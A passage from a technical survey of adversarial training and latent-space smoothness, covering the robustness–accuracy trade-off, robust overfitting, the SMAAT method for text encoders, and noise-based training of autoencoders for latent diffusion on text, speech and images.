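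| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Exact matches | Mean gap to the ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels per pixel value | 98 | 87.49 | 53.44 | 41 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 20 | 91.79 | 76.36 | 9 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, 8 levels | 38 | 66.61 | 32.12 | 10 | −13.96 |
| ImageNet, 4 levels | 30 | 73.12 | 46.69 | 30 | −8.52 |

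Only one of the 90 robust models was more accurate than its ordinarily trained counterpart, by 0.39 points on ImageNet. The ordinary models' accuracies come from other people's training runs, so differences in training recipe probably explain some of the accuracy gap. But some of the robust models trained on extra images, which should have narrowed it.

### A conflict in the data

Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that high accuracy and robustness are incompatible on some data. In their constructed example, as Yang and colleagues describe it, one strong feature equals the label except for occasional flips. The many other features are Gaussian, with means slightly above or below zero depending on the label.

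Suppose the strong feature is right 95% of the time, and there are 10,000 weak features with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 or −0.03, depending on the class. The average of the weak features has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. But an adversary who can change every feature by 0.06 can give all the weak features the mean of the other class, which reduces the average's accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a robust classifier can use a feature only if it stays predictive after the perturbation. According to *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026), Ilyas and colleagues attributed the trade-off in practice to such predictive but fragile features.

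The TRADES paper gives a simpler example, in which the input is a number between 0 and 1 and the label alternates between stripes exactly as wide as the adversary's budget. A classifier that learns the stripes is always right on clean inputs, but the adversary can always push an input into the next stripe. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

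Yang and colleagues replied that differently labelled images in the standard datasets lie several times further apart than the budget. This rules out the stripes, but not the weak features. In a sample of 50,000 points from my version of the Tsipras construction, the closest pair with different labels would still differ by more than 4 in some feature, about 70 times the budget. The sample would look well separated even though no classifier could be both robust and 99.9% accurate on new points. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the actual images, not the distribution behind them. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, have a better argument that a robust and accurate image classifier exists, which is that people already classify images robustly and accurately.

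Even if such a classifier exists, an algorithm may not be able to learn it from the available data. Prach and Lampert prove this with a family of problems in which every feature but one is +1 or −1. The label is an arbitrary function of these large features, and it is also the sign of the last feature, which is tiny.

For 50,000 training examples, the construction has 22 large features, which can combine in about 4.2 million ways. The training set covers at most 1.2% of these combinations, and their labels give no information about the others. An ordinary classifier is always right because it can use the tiny feature. An adversary can set that feature to zero, so a robust classifier can't rely on it and has to guess on almost every new example. Averaged over the family of problems, every learning algorithm has robust accuracy below 51%, although a perfectly robust classifier exists for each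 problem.

They also prove that enough data always solves the problem if the inputs are bounded and a robust classifier exists. But the number of examples in this guarantee grows exponentially with the number of input values. With the separation that Yang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, the number of examples would have more than 3,000 digits.

*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) analyses a related conflict in a theoretical model, where hard examples are those whose useful signal is smaller than the perturbation budget. If the signal is 0.02 and the budget is 0.03, the attack can turn the signal into −0.01, which points to the wrong class. Adding hard examples to adversarial training raises clean accuracy but lowers robust accuracy on hard test examples.

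The drop in clean accuracy also depends on how much weight training gives to clean images. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trains on a mixture of perturbation budgets, including zero. Drawing clean images more often raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.08% to 92.77%, and its accuracy at a budget of 8 levels from 43.45% to 44.85%. With a larger network, clean accuracy rose from 94.19% to 94.56%, but accuracy at 8 levels fell from 48.27% to 46.63%. Bunzel lists 93.02% for an ordinary ResNet-18, so a moderately robust network can come close to ordinary accuracy. Much of the usual gap on CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't seem inherent in the data.

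### Robust overfitting

In 2020, Rice and colleagues found that robust accuracy on test images drops sharply in the later stages of adversarial training. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists the main causes proposed since then as sharp loss landscapes and the memorisation of training examples that the network can't classify robustly. Stopping early and averaging the weights over training reduce the drop but don't eliminate it.

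Nobody has shown that adversarial training must lower accuracy. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that none of the proposed explanations identifies a fundamental limitation of the method. In its experiments, robust overfitting disappeared when the attacker maximised the margin by which a wrong class's score exceeds the correct class's, while the network still minimised the usual training loss.

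Robust overfitting explains poor accuracy on perturbed test images better than it explains the loss of clean accuracy. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's comparison are the least likely to have overfitted badly, yet they average 93.65% on clean images, compared with 95–96% for ordinary networks of the types most of them use.

The gap between training and test performance also depends on the kind of perturbation used in training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, trained 229 models on seven datasets. Adversarial training protected best against worst-case attacks, but it lowered clean accuracy and widened the generalisation gap. Training on random perturbations reduced accuracy and widened the gap less, but it also protected less against attacks.

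Their theory bounds the gap for adversarial training. With unlimited training data, the bound approaches

$$\frac{2L_\theta\,(4\beta\epsilon + 2L_\theta)}{2\beta_\theta + L_\theta^2}\;T,$$

where $T$ is the number of training steps and $\epsilon$ the budget. $L_\theta$ limits how fast the network's output changes with its weights. $\beta$ and $\beta_\theta$ limit how fast the gradient with respect to the weights changes with the input and with the weights. A larger budget raises the bound, and so does longer training, which fits robust overfitting. But the bound doesn't go to zero even when the budget is zero, although ordinary training generalises well with enough data. It is too loose to explain how large the gap is.

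Prach and Lampert's experiments are more informative because their networks have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 by design, so smoothness is guaranteed instead of estimated. An image is certified robust at radius $\epsilon$ if the correct class scores higher than every other by more than $\sqrt{2}\,\epsilon$. Prach and Lampert trained these networks on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 epochs without data augmentation. A plain fully connected network reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images at a Euclidean radius of 1, about seven times the usual 0.14, but it performed much worse on test images at every radius.

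This rules out the idea that such networks are too simple to fit the data robustly. It also shows that a large margin and a small Lipschitz constant on the training images don't guarantee good test accuracy. The margin bounds discussed earlier are usually too loose to guarantee it in this case either. A classifier can be smooth and robust at every training image just by comparing an input's distances to the training images, but this is a poor way to recognise new photographs.

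Each doubling of the training set added about 5 points of certified accuracy at the usual radius, while more computation on the same data added much less. Prach and Lampert also built a single 1-Lipschitz architecture that reached either 93.2% clean accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy, depending on the loss function. The limit on the Lipschitz constant was 1 in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. The loss functions differ in how large a margin they require, and requiring a large margin makes the task hard.

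### Perturbations that leave the data manifold

Natural images occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values, and researchers often picture that part as a curved surface, or manifold. An on-manifold perturbation turns an image into another plausible image, while an off-manifold one produces an image that would not occur naturally. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) attributes to Stutz and colleagues (2019) the claim that ordinary adversarial examples lie off the manifold, and that those on it are simply generalisation errors. If so, training on off-manifold examples should improve robustness, and training on on-manifold examples should improve accuracy on new data.

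Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2024) use this idea to explain why adversarial training lowers the clean accuracy of image classifiers but leaves that of text encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa about the same or slightly higher. Text encoders also gain less robustness. Their paper, *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training*, was revised and presented at ICML as *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* (2025).

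Their explanation relies on intrinsic dimension, the number of variables needed to describe the data. A crumpled sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 2 even though it sits in three-dimensional space. To estimate it, they divide each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest one. If the intrinsic dimension is $I$, this ratio exceeds $m$ with probability $m^{-I}$, so its median is about 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.04 in twenty. They then divide $I$ by the number of values in the layer. When the result is small, the data vary in only a few of the layer's directions, so a perturbation is more likely to point off the manifold.

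This normalised dimension falls with depth in BERT and RoBERTa, but rises in three image models and three language models that generate text (LLaMA-2, Vicuna and Mistral). Altinisik and colleagues plot these trends without giving the values. They also measured how far adversarial examples lie from the clean data. For each layer, they found the main directions of variation among clean inputs and computed how much of an adversarial example's representation lay outside them. Adversarial examples were furthest off the manifold in the late layers of the text encoders and in the early layers of the other models. Since standard adversarial training perturbs the input, it should train image models mostly on off-manifold examples and text encoders mostly on on-manifold ones.

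This comparison is confounded because the attacks differ as well as the models. The image attack, PGD, adds arbitrary pixel patterns. The text attack, TextFooler, replaces words with similar words, so the perturbed input still consists of ordinary words. The attack, rather than the architecture, may therefore explain why adversarial examples are on-manifold in BERT's early layers. The method also treats the manifold as flat, which only roughly approximates a curved surface.

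### SMAAT

The practical result of this work is a training method called SMAAT. It perturbs the layer with the lowest normalised intrinsic dimension, which in BERT and RoBERTa is the last one. It freezes all the layers before that, perturbs the code that the encoder produces for the whole text, and retrains only the classifier on top. FreeLB++, the main rival that perturbs word embeddings (the vectors that represent words at the input), works on the first layer. These are the clean accuracies and, after the slash, the average accuracies under three word-substitution attacks, in percent:

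| Encoder and training | AG News (topics) | IMDB (film reviews) | Yelp (business reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 94.5 / 34.2 | 92.2 / 8.7 | 97.0 / 8.0 |
| BERT, FreeLB++ | 95.1 / 47.1 | 93.2 / 32.6 | 95.6 / 10.6 |
| BERT, SMAAT | 94.6 / 73.5 | 92.2 / 67.4 | 97.0 / 75.9 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 94.7 / 30.5 | 94.0 / 3.8 | 97.9 / 15.7 |
| RoBERTa, FreeLB++ | 95.6 / 55.8 | 94.3 / 18.1 | 97.0 / 39.9 |
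| RoBERTa, SMAAT | 94.6 / 76.9 | 93.5 / 72.9 | 98.0 / 82.6 |

SMAAT made all six classifiers far more robust and lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.5 points. It also takes little compute, because the attack only has to pass through the last layer. According to the 2024 version, it uses 25–33% of the GPU time of standard adversarial training, but according to the ICML abstract, it cuts GPU time by 25–33%. The speedup reported in the 2024 version, about three times, supports the larger saving.

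Since the encoder is frozen, replacing a given word moves the code exactly as far as before, so none of this robustness comes from a smoother encoder. The new classifier must rely on directions in the code that these attacks affect less. Part of the gain could also come from a harder search, because these attacks choose words by how much each one lowers the classifier's confidence, which is a poor guide when that confidence barely changes.

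In a further experiment, Altinisik and colleagues avoided the problem of comparing different attacks by varying only the layer they trained adversarially, using eight layers of BERT on the Yelp data. Robustness under TextFooler rose with depth, as their theory predicts. Clean accuracy stayed about the same, although the theory predicts better generalisation from the early layers, which have more on-manifold examples. For an image model and for LLaMA-2, perturbing only the last layer was no better than ordinary training, which fits the theory.

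Image experiments give better evidence for the generalisation claim. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) trains a detector of AI-generated images. It makes on-manifold examples by perturbing the random noise from which a diffusion model starts and then generating the image as usual, so the result is still a plausible generated image. Training on these examples raised the average score on images from other generators from 79.19 to 94.63. Training on pixel perturbations also helped, but much less. The on-manifold examples also gave the detector more varied training images, which could explain some of their advantage.

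### Smoothing away useful detail

Adversarial training may also lower accuracy because the directions it makes the network ignore carry information about the class. Prach and Lampert tested whether CIFAR-10 has such directions by splitting the images into principal components, in order of decreasing variance:

| Components kept, out of 3,072 | Share of the variance | Clean test accuracy of an ordinary network |
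|---|---|---|
| First 16 | 72% | 43% |
| All but the first 512 | 2% | 85% |
| Last 1,024 | 0.02% | 39% |

Ordinary networks get most of their accuracy from variation that is tiny compared with the overall brightness patterns. Prach and Lampert conclude that robust classifiers cannot use this variation. That is clearly right for the last 1,024 components. Assuming a standard deviation of about 0.25 per pixel value, images typically have a length of about 0.2 in those components, and the adversary can move an image by up to 0.14. But the typical length in the components after the first 512 is about 2, or 14 times the adversary's limit, so a robust classifier might still be able to use them despite their small variance.

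Another experiment gives more direct evidence. Without components 17 to 512, an ordinary network reached 86% test accuracy, but a 1-Lipschitz network reached only 35% robust accuracy. These components seem to matter much more to a robust classifier than to an ordinary one.

In *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2025) show in a theoretical model that a classifier can defend some directions in the data without losing accuracy. So the loss of accuracy depends on where the smoothing acts as well as how strong it is.

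In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and picked out images that it classified correctly but misclassified under an attack with a tenth of the usual perturbation budget. Reducing the perturbation of these images to that tenth during training, which smooths the model less around them, raised clean accuracy and barely changed robust accuracy. Doing the same to the other images greatly reduced robustness.

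They conclude that a network's internal representation should be allowed to change under a perturbation as long as the label stays the same. Their ideal is that if a full perturbation $\Delta$ moves a layer's output by some amount, then a fraction $\mu$ of it moves the output by the same fraction:

$$h(x + \mu\Delta) - h(x) = \mu\left(h(x + \Delta) - h(x)\right)$$

Like GradAlign, this rules out sudden jumps but does not limit the slope, so it is a different goal from low sensitivity, although both are called smoothness.

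Asante and colleagues also perturb only some of the images, but choose them by measured sensitivity. They copy each image with a flip, crop or similar change that keeps the label, then divide the change in class scores by the Euclidean distance between the image and its copy. Perturbing only the 20–30% of images with the highest ratios gave robust accuracy comparable to or higher than that of other adversarial training methods.

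Asante and colleagues prove that the ratio never exceeds the local Lipschitz constant, but the proof holds only if the altered copy lies within the neighbourhood where the constant is defined. Flipping a photograph usually changes it far more than an attack with a budget of 8 levels. The score therefore mostly measures how the network responds to large, plausible changes, which may be why it picks out different images from those near the decision boundary.

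### Where adversarial training helps

Text encoders are the best-known case in which adversarial training can improve clean accuracy. Words are discrete, so the adversary usually perturbs their embeddings. FreeLB (2020) takes several attack steps, then updates the weights once using the gradients from all of them. SMART (2020) penalises changes in the model's predictions when the embeddings change, much as TRADES does for images.

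The gains in Altinisik and colleagues' classification tests are small. FreeLB++ raised clean accuracy by 0.3 to 1.0 points in four of the six comparisons in the table, and lowered it by 0.9 and 1.4 points in the two on Yelp. Each test set has 1,000 texts, so a one-point gain means ten more texts classified correctly, which could easily be chance. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, FreeLB++ raised average accuracy over four datasets from 85.9% to 86.3% for BERT and from 89.3% to 89.6% for RoBERTa.

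Two of their other tasks showed larger gains. In a filter that detects harmful prompts, tested on about 4,600 examples, FreeLB++ raised clean accuracy from 95.4% to 98.6% for BERT and from 94.8% to 98.6% for RoBERTa. DistilBERT, which started at 98.7%, didn't improve. The gains for BERT and RoBERTa are too large to be sampling noise, but the ordinary filters used a different learning rate, so the perturbations may not explain all of the improvement. In a system that retrieves passages to answer questions, the share of relevant passages among the top ten results rose from 36.4% to 39.6%.

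Altinisik and colleagues didn't measure how far the encoder's output moves under a perturbation, before or after training, so their results can't show whether smoothness caused the improvements. SMAAT's robustness is evidence that a text classifier can become robust without its encoder becoming less sensitive.

Transfer to new tasks is the other promising case. Salman and colleagues reported in 2020 that adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers were often better starting points for other image-classification tasks than ordinary ones, despite their lower accuracy on ImageNet. They trained the classifiers further on each new task, whereas the adversarially fine-tuned CLIP encoders discussed earlier, which lost accuracy on most new datasets, classified the new images without further training.

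Robustness can also transfer to new tasks. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) analyses simplified transformers that learn a new classification task from clean examples in their input, without changing their weights. After adversarial pretraining on a family of such tasks, they classify robustly on tasks outside the pretraining set. The result is theoretical, covers Gaussian data, and concerns robustness rather than better clean accuracy.

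Features learned without adversarial training can also transfer robustness. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) trained small classifiers on frozen features from ordinary diffusion models, using no adversarial examples, and the classifiers were somewhat robust. This took less compute than adversarial training, but both clean and robust accuracy were lower than in the best adversarially trained networks.

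## Do smoother latent spaces give better generated samples?

In latent diffusion, the decoder receives codes from a diffusion model rather than an encoder. These codes are slightly wrong, and a decoder that is very sensitive to small errors will spoil the output. Experiments on text, sound and images mostly fit this explanation. Autoencoders trained with noise added to their codes tend to give better samples, up to some best amount of noise. But this explanation concerns the decoder's smoothness, while adversarial training of an encoder acts on the map from inputs to codes.

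### How an error in the code reaches the image

Suppose the diffusion model should have produced the code $z$ but produced $z + e$. For a small error, the decoded image changes by about $J_D e$, where $J_D$ is the decoder's Jacobian. If the errors in the individual numbers of the code are independent, with standard deviation $s$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|D(z+e) - D(z)\|_2^2\right] \approx s^2 \, \|J_D\|_F^2.$$

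As with random noise on an input, the decoder's average sensitivity matters more than its worst-case sensitivity, because nothing aligns the diffusion model's errors with the decoder's most sensitive direction.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Sampling Perturbations with Variance Expansion Loss for Latent Diffusion Models*, derive the same quantity from the training of a VAE. When the decoder receives a draw from a posterior with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected reconstruction error is about

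$$\|x - D(\mu)\|_2^2 + \sigma^2 \, \|J_D(\mu)\|_F^2.$$

A wide posterior thus penalises a sensitive decoder, which is the smoothing effect described earlier, but training can also lower the resulting error by shrinking $\sigma$. In their image VAE with a KL weight of $10^{-6}$, the posterior variance fell to about $10^{-8}$. The decoder therefore trained only on codes within about 0.0001 of a real image's code in each dimension. An error of 0.1 from the diffusion model would be a thousand times larger.

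If the codes follow a standard normal distribution, the average of $\|J_D\|_F^2$ can't be smaller than the total variance of the decoded images (the Gaussian Poincaré inequality), which limits how smooth the decoder can become. In the running example, where each pixel value has a standard deviation of 0.25, that variance is 12,288. At this minimum, an error of 0.1 in every number of the code changes each pixel value by about 6 brightness levels. For the same error, a decoder ten times as sensitive changes each value by about 64 levels, which ruins the picture. A decoder can go below the minimum only if the images become less varied or the codes leave holes in the latent space.

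In earlier work on GANs, the StyleGAN paper measured decoder smoothness by "path length", the perceptual change in the image for a small step in latent space. "Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN" (2019), which presented StyleGAN2, reported that shorter paths tended to go with better-looking images. It added a penalty that favours a constant amount of change per step, because rewarding the least possible change would favour a generator that always draws the same image. A GAN draws its codes exactly from a known distribution, so a smooth generator has no error in the code to absorb, and the benefit must have had a different cause.

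### When does a smoother encoder help the decoder?

As explained earlier, an encoder that shrinks the difference between two real images forces the decoder to enlarge it again. The decoder never has to reproduce pixel noise, however, so the encoder can ignore noise without making decoding harder. Adversarial training of the encoder therefore doesn't harm the decoder as long as it removes only the encoder's response to noise, but it doesn't make the decoder smoother either.

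Training the decoder on noisy codes can make the encoder steeper. Suppose two similar images must decode differently and the noise in the code has standard deviation $\sigma$. Their codes must be $4\sigma$ apart for the decoder to distinguish them about 98% of the time. Raising $\sigma$ from 0.01 to 0.5 raises this distance from 0.04 to 2, so the encoder has to place the same two images fifty times as far apart.

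The encoder and decoder can both be smooth if similar images get nearby codes and dissimilar images get distant ones, because neither map then has to stretch much. A smooth encoder might also help by keeping traces of pixel noise out of the codes, which may make them easier for the diffusion model to learn and so reduce $e$. SRL-VAE kept its decoder frozen, so it could only have gained in this second way, and its generator's FID barely changed.

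### Text: noise before and after the encoder

In *Compressed and Smooth Latent Space for Text Diffusion Modeling*, Meshchaninov, Chimbulatov and colleagues (2025) first trained an autoencoder only to recover the right words. It compressed 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) into 16 vectors and recovered every token, but diffusion models trained on codes of this type generated poor text.

Their remedy, Cosmos, adds corruption in two places during training. A frozen language model, BERT, turns the text into hidden states, which a trained compressor turns into the code. Cosmos either zeroes 30% of the hidden-state vectors or mixes noise into all of them, and the autoencoder must recover the clean ones. This teaches the compressor to ignore disturbances in its input, much as adversarial training would, but with random disturbances instead of worst-case ones. Cosmos also zeroes 40% of the numbers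 in the code, which trains the decoder to handle damaged codes.

The table adds these changes one at a time. MAUVE measures how closely the generated texts as a group match real ones, with a maximum of 1. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, so fluent text scores low. The mismatch is the mean squared difference between a generated code and the code the encoder gives to the text decoded from it.

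| Training (cumulative) | Mismatch | MAUVE | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token accuracy only | 0.721 | 0.294 | 71.5 |
| Plus error in the hidden states | 0.619 | 0.464 | 57.1 |
| Plus corrupted hidden states | 0.582 | 0.767 | 33.6 |
| Plus corrupted codes | 0.499 | 0.836 | 30.2 |

Every step improved all three measures, but not in proportion. Corrupting the hidden states raised MAUVE by 0.303 and reduced the mismatch by only 0.037, while corrupting the codes raised MAUVE by 0.069 and reduced the mismatch by 0.083. If the decoder's handling of faulty codes were the main limit on quality, I would expect the larger drop in mismatch to come with the larger rise in MAUVE. The order of the steps may explain part of this, since MAUVE had less room left to rise by the end. Raising the share of zeroed numbers in the code from 40% to 50% lowered MAUVE to 0.724.

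The finished decoder recovered the original text almost perfectly after noise with a standard deviation of 1 was added to the code. If the codes were normalised first, as they are for diffusion, the noise was as large as the codes' spread. Such recovery is possible in principle because a text of 128 tokens from BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 contains at most about 1,900 bits of information, while a code of 12,288 numbers with equal amounts of signal and noise can carry about 6,100. The decoder can therefore be flat around each code, so that moderate noise doesn't change any words. An image decoder can't do this to the same extent, because images vary continuously.

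Cosmos also did better in an interpolation test. Meshchaninov and colleagues blended the codes of two random texts, added diffusion noise, removed it with the diffusion model and measured the perplexity of the decoded text, averaged over 1,000 pairs. Perplexity rose with distance from the two original codes for both autoencoders, but much faster for the one trained only on tokens. Denoising pulls each blend back towards real codes before decoding, so the results depend on both the diffusion model and the decoder.

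### Text: training everything at once

The clearest test of how much noise is best comes from LDLM, a 2026 language model whose encoder, decoder and diffusion model Meshchaninov and colleagues train together. They added Gaussian noise to the decoder's input during training but not during generation. These are the results on 128-token web texts, with MAUVE now on a scale of 0 to 100. Entropy measures how varied the words within a text are.

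| Noise (standard deviation) | Perplexity | MAUVE | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 702.2 | 0.6 | 3.58 |
| 0.5 | 288.9 | 3.3 | 4.23 |
| 1 | 98.5 | 81.7 | 4.23 |
| 2 | 74.2 | 87.3 | 4.24 |
| 3 | 66.3 | 89.1 | 4.25 |
| 4 | 38.1 | 0.4 | 2.19 |
| Real texts | 25.7 | 100 | 4.27 |

The results depend almost entirely on the noise level. With little noise, the model hardly works, and texts decoded from the midpoint between two random codes are also poor. Both improve as the noise increases, until the model collapses at a noise level of 4. The collapsed model has the best perplexity in the table because it writes repetitive text, which is easy for a language model to predict. Both papers score their interpolation tests by perplexity, so a latent space that collapsed this way could appear very smooth.

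The noise levels are hard to compare because the encoder can enlarge its codes to offset more noise. Meshchaninov and colleagues observe that the codes do spread out. The diffusion loss instead favours smaller codes, which are easier to denoise. At a noise level of 4, this effect appears to dominate, and the codes stay too small to decode.

A further comparison keeps the decoder noise at 3 but trains the autoencoder first, then freezes the encoder and trains the diffusion model. Perplexity was 152.3 and MAUVE 34.0, far worse than with joint training, so this decoder noise is not enough by itself to produce good samples. One possible reason is that without a diffusion loss to keep the codes small, the encoder can enlarge them until noise of 3 hardly matters. Another is that joint training makes the codes easier to denoise in ways unrelated to the decoder.

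At a noise level of 1, training the autoencoder to reproduce the hidden states of the language model GPT-2 instead of exact tokens also raised MAUVE from 15.1 to 81.7. Meshchaninov and colleagues explain that a token loss forces the codes of different texts apart, whereas with hidden states the decoder can output an average of two similar texts with little increase in the loss. The hidden-state loss therefore allows similar texts to have nearby codes, the arrangement in which both maps can be smooth.

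### Sound: a ranking that holds for one score

Luebs and colleagues measured the decoder's tolerance to noise directly, using audio autoencoders trained with and without PoDAR, their penalty on how far the code moves when a recording gets louder or quieter. They ran the noise test described earlier, which scales the noise to the spread of the codes, on 40 ten-second speech clips at ten noise strengths from 0.001 to 1. They also trained a text-to-speech generator on each set of codes and scored its speech with UTMOS, which predicts how natural listeners would find it, and speaker similarity, which compares the generated voice with the voice it should imitate.

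| Autoencoder | Rank by tolerance to noise | UTMOS | Speaker similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL weight $10^{-4}$, with PoDAR | 1 | 4.17 | 0.595 |
| KL weight $10^{-4}$, without | 2 | 4.10 | 0.559 |
| KL weight $10^{-6}$, with PoDAR | 3 | 3.97 | 0.647 |
| KL weight $10^{-6}$, without | 4 | 3.75 | 0.592 |

UTMOS follows the ranking exactly on this English test set. Speaker similarity doesn't, and the third-ranked autoencoder has the best score by a wide margin. Luebs and colleagues call the match inconclusive on their two other test sets, where most UTMOS differences were small. The comparison also covers only four autoencoders, and the two pairs differ in architecture as well as KL weight. Luebs and colleagues had hoped that geometric measures such as this one could replace the slow training of a generator, but found that the measures detected only large differences.

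The comparison within each pair is more relevant to the encoder. PoDAR's penalty limits the encoder's response to one kind of input change, loudness. With the penalty, the decoder tolerated more noise, and the generator scored higher on both measures and needed about half as many training steps to reach the baseline's speaker similarity. So smoothing an encoder can help generation, at least when it removes variation that the rest of the code doesn't need. However, loudness is a large, structured change with its own channel in the code, which makes it very different from the tiny perturbations used in adversarial training.

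### Images: compact codes

Li and colleagues argue that the codes of ordinary image autoencoders are too compact for reliable generation. In a two-dimensional toy problem, an autoencoder with a weak KL term squeezed its codes into a thin needle shape. It reconstructed better than the autoencoder it was compared with, and the diffusion model trained on its codes reached a lower loss, but the samples were much worse because small deviations pushed them off the needle. The toy sampler adds no randomness after the first draw, so these deviations come from prediction errors and the limited number of steps.

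Their Variance Expansion loss replaces the KL term with $\lambda/\sigma^2$ and a weak penalty on very large codes. Balanced against the reconstruction error above, it gives

$$\sigma = \left(\frac{\lambda}{\|J_D\|_F^2}\right)^{1/4},$$

so the posterior narrows where the decoder is sensitive, but only slowly. The new loss lowered FID by 9% to 22% in four comparisons, with two autoencoders and two types of generator. Reconstruction became slightly worse, with PSNR falling from 26.05 to 25.23 decibels for one autoencoder and from 27.43 to 26.54 for the other.

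One would expect a stronger KL term to achieve the same by widening the posterior. They tried this too, with a smaller autoencoder on ImageNet:

| Loss | Posterior variance | PSNR | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, weight $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-8}$ | 27.12 | 23.12 |
| KL, weight 0.1 | 0.001 | 26.23 | 23.16 |
| KL, weight 1 | 0.07 | 25.45 | 23.18 |
| KL, weight 2 | 0.19 | 25.08 | 23.31 |
| KL, weight 8 | 0.94 | 22.29 | 27.54 |
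| Variance Expansion | 0.06 | 26.31 | 18.90 |

The variance rose more than ten-million-fold between the first and fourth rows, but FID stayed at about 23. At nearly the same variance, the KL and Variance Expansion losses gave FIDs of 23.18 and 18.90. Wide posteriors can't explain the improvement by themselves, which casts some doubt on the idea that noise tolerance was what was missing.

Li and colleagues credit the way their variance adapts to the decoder's local sensitivity. But the KL term contains $-\frac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2$, so by the same reasoning it also leads to an adaptive variance, $\beta/(2\|J_D\|_F^2 + \beta)$. The new loss also differs in leaving the posterior means nearly free, while the KL term pulls them towards zero. The codes may be laid out quite differently, or may have spread out so far that a variance of 0.06 is relatively small. The paper gives neither the spread of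 the codes nor the decoder's error under noise on ImageNet, so the cause remains open.

Singh and Lagun (2025), in *Latent Stochastic Interpolants*, avoid part of this problem by training the encoder, decoder and generator together on ImageNet. They also bound the codes, so the encoder can't reduce the effect of the noise by making the codes larger. A noiseless encoder gave the worst FID. FID improved with more noise in the code, then worsened, as in LDLM. The noise changes both the decoder and the distribution the generator has to learn, and Singh and Lagun did not measure the smoothness of either map.

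### Images: predicting from corrupted codes

Yue, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RoAR-VAE*, use noise mainly to reorganise the codes. They corrupt a normalised code as $z_t = (1-t)z + t\varepsilon$, with Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ and $t$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so some codes are almost pure noise. In RobustAlign, an auxiliary network learns to predict the clean image's features, as extracted by the pretrained vision model DINOv2, from $z_t$. In RobustRecon, an extra decoder learns to reconstruct the clean image from $z_t$. Both are discarded after training. The decoder that produces the final images trains on clean codes, apart from the small amount of noise from sampling the VAE's own very narrow posterior.

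They then trained the same text-to-image generator on each set of codes. After 32,000 steps, it scored 47.60 on GenEval, which checks whether images contain what the prompt asked for, with codes from a plain autoencoder. With RobustAlign it scored 60.89, and with REPA-E, an earlier method that trains the autoencoder alongside a diffusion model, 60.60. An experiment with all parts of the method shows how much the noise contributes. The scores are averages over GenEval and two similar tests:

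| Extra training objectives | Codes corrupted? | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50.50 |
| Both | No | 58.47 |
| RobustRecon only | Yes | 59.38 |
| RobustAlign only | Yes | 62.49 |
| Both | Yes | 63.86 |

About 8 of the 13 points gained came without noise, and corrupting the codes added the other 5. These scores measure prompt following early in training and may not carry over to the quality of images from a fully trained generator.

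This is not adversarial training, because the noise is random and is added after the encoder. Yue and colleagues explain its effect by the signal-to-noise ratio, which is $(1-t)^2\nu/t^2$ along a direction where the codes have variance $\nu$. At $t = 0.5$, the ratio is 4 for a variance of 4 and 0.25 for a variance of 0.25. The encoder therefore does best by storing important information along the directions of large variance, which diffusion models tend to learn first. On this account, the benefit comes from an easier learning problem and has little to do with whether the final decoder is smooth.

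### Why no generator can be smooth everywhere

Real data often fall into separate groups, and a continuous map can't jump from one group to another. Suppose a generator turns standard normal noise into outputs, has Lipschitz constant $L$, and must produce two equally common groups that lie a distance $\Delta$ apart. Somewhere in the noise space there is a strip at least $\Delta/L$ wide whose outputs belong to neither group. The share of samples that fall into it is at least

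$$1 - 2\,\Phi\left(-\frac{\Delta}{2L}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. For the earlier one-pixel images, dark and bright pixels are 0.8 apart. With $L = 4$, at least 8% of samples are implausible greys, and with $L = 40$ at least 0.8% are. A smoother generator produces more of them.

Kalinin (2026), in *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation*, works out what happens inside a VAE with the best possible decoder for squared error. Where the posteriors of two classes overlap, this decoder outputs a blend of the two. For two equally common classes $\pm a$ and a one-dimensional code,

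$$D(z) = a \tanh\left(\frac{z}{\ell}\right),$$

where $\ell$ is the width of the transition. Weaker regularisation narrows the transition but never removes it. By Kalinin's formulas, a hundredfold cut in the KL weight can narrow it from about 0.13 to only about 0.06, in units of the codes' overall spread. A test on handwritten zeros and ones did not confirm the predicted widths. He measured them from the posterior means alone, though, and these ignore the width of each posterior.

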